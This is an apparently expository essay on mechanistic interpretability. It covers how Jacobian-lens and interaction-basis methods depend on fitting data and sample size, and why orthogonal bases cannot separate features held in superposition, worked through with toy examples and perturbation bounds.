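Training narrows the choice. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which for a ReLU neuron is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. The singular vectors of a trained MLP matrix are therefore less arbitrary than the example suggests, but they depend on the training method as well as on the function. They also depend on the training data, which shaped the weights, although computing the SVD requires no further choice of inputs.

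### How many texts an average needs

The J-lens needs few texts to become useful. The appendix of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* varies the number of texts from 1 to 1,000 and measures how well the lens finds unstated concepts and how much the model's output changes when the lens's directions are removed. Ten texts were enough to beat the earlier lenses, and adding more brought only modest improvements. These tests don't show that the directions themselves have stopped changing as texts are added.

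*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis on a discussion forum, reports that in GPT-2 medium the error in the averaged Jacobian fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts, so going from 10 texts to 1,000 reduces it tenfold. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many texts to reach the same accuracy.

A small error in the matrix has different consequences for different directions. A J-lens vector is the product of an unembedding row and the averaged Jacobian, so a small error in the Jacobian produces a proportionally small error in the vector. Singular vectors of the same matrix can move much further. Ostrow and colleagues use a standard theorem for this: if the error has size e and the gap between the k-th and next singular values is Δ, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated leading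 k-dimensional subspaces is at most

e / (Δ − e)

An error of 0.1 can turn the subspace by at most 6.4 degrees when the gap between singular values is 1, but by up to 90 degrees when the gap is 0.2. Methods that rank singular directions, such as the split into live and quiet directions in *Shaped SAEs*, therefore need more data than estimating the J-lens vectors does if the cut falls where the singular values are close together.

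Most public lenses rely on small samples. *jspace lenses*, by the developer solarkyle, fitted lenses for five open models on 75 or 100 Wikipedia passages. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a demonstration site, recommends about 100 texts for a first lens, but the released lenses it offers use 1,000. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* used 25 documents from a general collection. Its code reproduced a published lens for another model with a cosine similarity of 0.9984, but apparently with the same settings, so the match tests the code and not the choice of texts.

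There is less evidence for LIB. Bushnaq and colleagues computed M from 500 sequences for GPT-2 small and 50,000 for TinyStories-1M. The gap is wider relative to the size of M, because GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions and TinyStories-1M's has 64. For the residual stream alone, M has about 295,000 distinct entries in GPT-2 and 2,080 in TinyStories-1M, which works out to about 1.7 tokens per entry for GPT-2 and 4,800 for TinyStories-1M. Each token supplies a whole Jacobian, so 1.7 tokens per entry may still be workable, but the directions with small eigenvalues could easily be noise. Computing the basis twice from separate halves of the data would show how many directions recur.

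In the neutrino model, such a check recovered almost the same leading eigenvector of M. The modular addition experiment also tested new inputs, in a simpler setting. Bushnaq and colleagues fitted LIB on the 30% of number pairs used for training, then removed edges and required the network to keep 99.9% accuracy on the other 70%. The basis still worked on those other pairs, although they follow exactly the same rule as the training pairs.

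### Refitting on other kinds of text

Using more texts of one kind reduces random error but can't show what happens with another kind. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting their corpus, omitting the first few tokens of each text, and omitting positions followed by punctuation or other symbols. None of these changes meaningfully improved the lens, so the default is a reasonable choice. However, two lenses can score equally well and still give different tokens for the same activation.

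Ostrow and colleagues tested whether the properties of a lens carry over to new material. They fitted lenses on 512 Wikipedia articles, took the leading 50 singular directions, and measured their effects on 80 news articles, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. They split each direction's gain in the averaged Jacobian into three factors: the average size of its effect, how well the effect agrees across later positions in a text, and how well it agrees across texts.

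Suppose a small step changes an output by 5 and 1 at two later positions in one text, and by −3 and 1 in another. The average size of these changes is 2.5. Averaging within each text gives 3 and −1, with an average size of 2, so the agreement between positions is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Averaging over both texts gives 1, so the agreement between texts is 1/2. The gain is the product, 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

In all four models, the lens directions had more consistent effects on the new texts than random directions did, and all three factors declined steadily down the ranking. The order learned from Wikipedia carried over to quite different English prose. A lens fitted on contracts or recipes might still have different directions, and Ostrow and colleagues list their use of a single fitting dataset as a limitation.

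*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested refitting directly, with less reassuring results. It fitted separate lenses on English and Chinese text and applied both to the same activations in Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. On a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. The top tokens differed in 51 to 80% of cases, depending on the setting, with 100 fitting texts per lens, and in 54 to 79% with 300. Tripling the data barely changed the disagreement, so too few texts can't be the main cause. English and German lenses also disagreed often.

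The direction may have changed much less than its label. Suppose a step along one direction raises an English word's score by 2 in English texts and its Chinese translation's score by 2 in Chinese texts. The direction then has a different label in each lens, although its role is the same in both languages. *Sparse Readout Prism* partly supports this explanation. It splits each token's score into contributions from learned features, and the same feature often contributed most in both lenses. But in one setting, this was true only 26 to 28% of the time for English and Chinese, so translation doesn't explain every difference.

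*JLD* (2026) uses a Jacobian lens on an image encoder to measure how different two pictures look. It fits the lens on 100 unlabelled images. For a new domain, it recommends changing only these images unless separate tests justify changing other settings.

Researchers who study chat models must also choose which version's weights to use when fitting the lens, because later training changes them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted a lens on 616 general texts using the base version of Olmo 3 7B, then applied it unchanged to three later versions. Using one lens makes the readings comparable, but they would not reflect any change that later training made to how a direction affects the output. Refitting the lens for each version on the same texts would isolate the effect of the new weights, and refitting it for one version on chat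 logs would isolate the effect of the texts.

Comparing two refitted lenses also requires a measure of distance. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing how well each lens reconstructs the model's activations using only a few of its vectors. Two lenses are close if their reconstruction errors are nearly equal on typical inputs. This standard is lenient because lenses with different vectors can make equal errors. For example, if every activation lies along (1, 1), a lens with only the horizontal direction and one with only the vertical direction make errors of the same size, so their distance is zero. Measuring the errors also requires a set of inputs, so the comparison again depends on the choice of data.

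### Weight decay and unused directions

The interaction basis drops directions along which the activations don't vary. A new input could vary along one of them, and weights that had no effect on the fitting data would then matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay makes such directions harmless:

1. Rotate the layer to its PCA axes. This doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay has the same effect in the new coordinates.
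2. Weights that read an axis with zero variance don't affect the output on any training input, so the training loss gives no reason to keep them.
3. Weight decay pushes these weights towards zero.
4. If a later input varies along the axis, the network ignores the variation.

For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of its initial value remains.

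The argument is plausible, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't test it experimentally, and it is weaker for networks trained with Adam, the standard optimiser. Suppose the second of two activations is always twice the first, so the training activations have no component along the unused direction (2, −1). The gradients for the two weights are then in the ratio 1 to 2, and ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2), perpendicular to the unused direction. Adam rescales each weight's update separately and may move both by the same amount, along (1, 1), which is partly along the unused direction. Weight decay then has to counteract these updates, and the weights' component along the unused direction needn't reach zero.

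Rare directions are a greater problem. Consider a weight w that should equal 1 and reads an activation that is 10 on one input in 100,000 and zero otherwise. If training minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of 0.0001w², the total is

0.001(w − 1)² + 0.0001w²

The minimum is at w = 0.91, so the network keeps most of the weight and outputs 9.1 on the rare input. If the activation were only 1 on that input, the same penalty would shrink w to 0.09. Weight decay shrinks a weight less when the mean squared activation over the training data is larger relative to the penalty, and a few large activations can raise that mean enough to preserve the weight. But a set of 10,000 inputs used to fit the basis has about a 90% chance of not including the rare input. The activation would then have zero variance in G, and the interaction basis would drop a direction that the network uses.

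Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a network whose rarely active inputs also kept large weights, although their theorem assumes weight decay. Removing directions with low average curvature from OLMo-2 7B made it worse at reciting memorised passages. Weight decay may justify ignoring directions that go unused across the whole training set, but the dataset used to fit a basis is usually far smaller.

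### Whether dependence on data is a defect

One view is that a description of a network should depend only on the network. The weights don't change with the corpus, so a direction that appears or disappears when the corpus changes partly describes the corpus. This matters most for anticipating unusual behaviour, because the inputs that cause it are likely to be missing from the data used to fit the basis. The singular vectors of the weights are independent of the corpus, although they depend on the scale of the hidden neurons.

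The opposite view is that features exist only relative to the inputs a network processes. The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues reflects this view because it compares networks only on a chosen dataset. A weight matrix responds to many directions that no text produces, and listing them would reveal little about how the network handles language. Two activations that are always equal on real inputs carry the same information, even if a constructed input could make them differ.

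The second view is more convincing for ordinary behaviour, as long as the claim is limited to the data. "This activation tends to promote the word 'London' in English text" remains true whatever a Chinese lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues made a broader claim about the network when they treated English tokens for a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model does its intermediate computation in English. *Sparse Readout Prism* gives good reason to doubt that claim, because the language of the tokens can change with the fitting text.

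Enlarging a general corpus is an inefficient way to capture rare behaviour, because common inputs still dominate the average. An analyst who knows which inputs matter can instead fit a separate basis on them. Without that knowledge, the analyst can't rely on any of these averages to find a direction that the fitting data never activates.

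## Features that outnumber a layer's dimensions

The singular vectors and eigenvectors that form these bases are orthogonal, and there are never more of them than the layer has dimensions. If the network's features overlap or outnumber the layer's dimensions, better or more data can't make the axes match them all.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

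d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each input contains one feature, at strength 1. The next weight matrix W has these three vectors as its rows and feeds into ReLU, so each feature has its own neuron. When feature 1 is present, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first neuron fires.

The SVD of W misses this clean separation. Adding up the three matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ gives

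WᵀW = 1.5 × identity

W therefore stretches every direction equally, so any two perpendicular axes are valid read directions. Software will still return a pair, but that pair gives no information about the features.

M takes ReLU into account, so it depends on how often each neuron is active. If feature 1 appears on 50% of inputs and the others on 25% each, then

M = 0.5d₁d₁ᵀ + 0.25d₂d₂ᵀ + 0.25d₃d₃ᵀ = diag(0.625, 0.375)

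The first eigenvector is horizontal and matches feature 1. The second is vertical, 30 degrees from the lines along d₂ and d₃, and matches no feature. If feature 2 is the common one instead, the first axis turns by 60 degrees to lie along d₂, although the network hasn't changed. If all three features are equally common, M is half the identity and again has no preferred axes. Whitening doesn't help, because in this example G is diagonal whenever M is, so the interaction basis has the same axes.

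At an input containing feature 1, the Jacobian has a single nonzero row, d₁, so a list of Jacobians from different inputs would show all three directions. The averaged Jacobian also keeps them as separate rows, which is why the J-lens can have more vectors than the layer has dimensions. M sums squares over all the outputs, and its eigenvectors can't recover the separate directions from that sum. The singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian can't recover them either.

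### The subspace and the directions within it

In n dimensions, M has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. Specifying n orthogonal directions and a weight for each takes exactly that many numbers, which leaves no entries for additional features. In two dimensions, M has three distinct entries, but specifying three unit directions and their weights takes six numbers. Very different sets of features can therefore give the same M. Two orthogonal features that each appear on half the inputs also give half the identity, so M doesn't even determine whether there are two features or three.

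What M does keep is the subspace that matters. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, studied functions of the form

f(x) = g₁(a₁·x) + g₂(a₂·x) + …

Every gradient of f is a weighted sum of the directions aᵢ, so the active subspace of f is the span of these directions. The method uses second derivatives to separate them. The matrix of second derivatives at any point is a weighted sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, with weights that vary from point to point. The method collects second-derivative matrices at many points and searches their span for rank-one matrices, which have the form aᵢaᵢᵀ.

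This method works for directions that aren't orthogonal, but the paper covers only cases with no more directions than dimensions. The method would fail for the three features above, even with smooth neurons, because the three matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so every direction would pass the test.

The features are still recoverable by other means. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) gives an algorithm for the same kind of function with any number of directions, assuming an analyst can choose inputs freely and observe the outputs with very little noise. The Fourier transform of each term is concentrated along a line in that term's direction, and the algorithm searches for these lines. It finds every direction with a clearly nonlinear response, up to sign, as long as no two directions are nearly parallel and no response is too steep.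 Nonlinearity is needed because, if the responses were linear, the output would depend only on the sum of the directions, which is zero for the three features above.

Superposition doesn't by itself make features impossible to identify. The limit comes from squaring and averaging. But Liu's theorem doesn't apply directly to a transformer, because its later layers combine many directions instead of adding up a separate response to each.

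Small models trained to store many features also tend towards the equal eigenvalues seen in the symmetrical example above. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, measure how much of a dimension each feature occupies. For unit vectors, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared dot products with every feature, including itself. Each of the three features above scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so together they fill both dimensions.

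Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions, and the features filled nearly all the dimensions. They proved that when the dimensions are completely full, the features fall into groups, and all the directions within a group's subspace have the same eigenvalue. In their illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. The eigenvalue is 1.5 throughout the plane and 2 along the axis. The eigenvectors can therefore separate the hand-game features from the coin features, but they can't separate "rock" from "paper".

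The features in these runs were all equally important and equally common, which favours symmetry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which first described such arrangements, cautions that they may be partly specific to its toy model.

Losing the individual directions within a subspace is also sometimes harmless. Ivanov and colleagues note that a model may place concepts in one subspace because of how they relate, as with the days of the week arranged in a circle. A person would then describe the plane containing the circle as one circular variable, and no single direction in it would be the right unit.

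### Why close singular values make the axes unstable

The bound that Ostrow and colleagues used for the averaged Jacobian limits how far a whole subspace can turn. For a single eigenvector, Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a bound that depends only on the gaps between the true eigenvalues:

sin θ ≤ 2e/Δ

Here θ is the angle between a true eigenvector and its estimate, e is again the size of the error, and Δ is now the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. A similar bound for singular vectors uses the gaps between squared singular values.

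In the three-feature example, moving five percentage points of the inputs from feature 1 to feature 2 adds an error of size 0.043 to M, whatever the original shares were.

| Original shares of features 1, 2 and 3 | Gap | Largest turn the bound allows | Actual turn of the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 20° | 7° |
| 35%, 32.5%, 32.5% | 0.025 | no limit | 70° |

The plane itself is much more stable. If the layer also had a third dimension that no neuron took input from, the gap between the plane's eigenvalues and zero would be about 0.49 in the second case. By Yu and colleagues' bound for subspaces, an error of the same size could then tilt the plane by at most about 15 degrees.

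More data makes the estimated axes converge, but not necessarily to features. In the first row, even a perfect estimate of M has a vertical second axis.

### The case for orthogonal axes

The number of features a layer stores matters less than the number each later component responds to. Suppose an attention head should respond to feature 1 in the query token and ignore the other two. Because the features overlap, the closest it can get to the ideal responses of 1, 0 and 0 is 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Under the theorem of Franco and colleagues, its read direction is still a multiple of d₁, so it aligns exactly with feature 1. This alignment is possible because the features are evenly spread, which also leaves W without preferred axes.

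Attention heads are promising for this reason. Each has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and the concentrated attention scores in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that only a few directions matter for any pair of tokens. But a low-rank head can still respond to more features than it has directions. In Franco and colleagues' overloaded heads, most singular vectors still matched one feature, but where weak pairs shared a direction, the head could mix them up. If a head should attend from A to B and from C to D, and both pairs use the same direction, it will also attend from A to D.

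Very unequal feature strengths also help. If the three features appear on 90%, 8% and 2% of inputs, the first eigenvector of M is less than 2 degrees from feature 1. If they appear on 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 20 degrees away. A large effect on the output helps in the same way as a high frequency, because large Jacobians dominate M. This mainly helps the strongest feature, because in two dimensions the second axis must be perpendicular to the first, wherever the other features lie.

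Tasks with few variables may not need superposition. A small network that mainly separates animals from vehicles can give that distinction its own direction, and LIB found such a direction in CIFAR-10 classifiers, though it later failed on language models. Neurons can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition, as the example of French text and questions showed, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by overlap between the features' directions.

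### Fewer directions for weights than for activations

The theory behind LIB suggests that many weights don't matter, while superposition suggests that activations need more directions than they have dimensions. A commenter on Apollo Research's announcement of LIB observed that both can be true, because the best basis for the weights could be undercomplete (fewer directions than dimensions) while the best basis for the activations is overcomplete. The commenter added that this would require a special and potentially fragile relationship to the data.

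The three features are an example of this. W has six weights, two for each neuron. The first neuron has weights (1, 0), and changing them to (1, t) doesn't change its response to feature 1. The neuron also stays off for the other two features as long as t is between −0.58 and 0.58. The same is true of the other neurons, so only three of the six directions in weight space affect the outputs. The activations need three directions, but the layer has only two dimensions.

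This depends on the features never appearing together. If features 1 and 2 both appear, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the first neuron outputs 0.5 + 0.87t, so t now matters. If all three appear at equal strength, they sum to zero. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can then distinguish them from an empty input. A change in the data can therefore increase the number of weights that matter and make the three-feature description fail.

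A theorem by Adler and Shavit, described by Shi and colleagues, also gives a general reason to expect a limit on the number of features that weights can handle. It concerns a family of simple logical tasks with few active inputs. A layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, but a network of fixed depth and numerical precision that can be set up for any task in the family can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. An m × m matrix has m² weights, so features can far outnumber dimensions without outnumbering weights. The limit applies to networks that must handle this whole family, and one particular task may need fewer weights.

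Methods that decompose weights can split a matrix into more read-write pairs than its rank. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to an SVD that allows these extra pairs and takes later nonlinearities into account. The method builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which also allows extra pairs to capture computation in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, like its predecessor in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tries to use as few parts as possible for each input.

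In the example, W has rank 2, so its SVD has two pairs. If these read the horizontal and vertical directions, an input with feature 2 needs both. But W is also the sum of three pairs, each reading one dᵢ and writing to one neuron. An input with feature 2 then needs only its own pair, because the others contribute only negative values, which ReLU removes. Minimising the number of pairs needed for each input therefore favours the feature directions, whereas the SVD does not single them out.

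Bushnaq and colleagues found that, on a small language model, the resulting parts were about as interpretable as those from transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation. The parts were also less likely to split one feature into several.

Each of the three pairs in the example uses the weights of a different neuron, so the pairs are orthogonal in weight space even though the features overlap in the layer. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) describes such separation as highly unlikely in real models, because it would limit how many circuits fit into a given set of weights. The paper therefore also tests its method on a toy model whose circuits share weights. If circuits in language models share weights too, an orthogonal basis for the weights could mix circuits together, just as an orthogonal basis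 for the activations mixes features.
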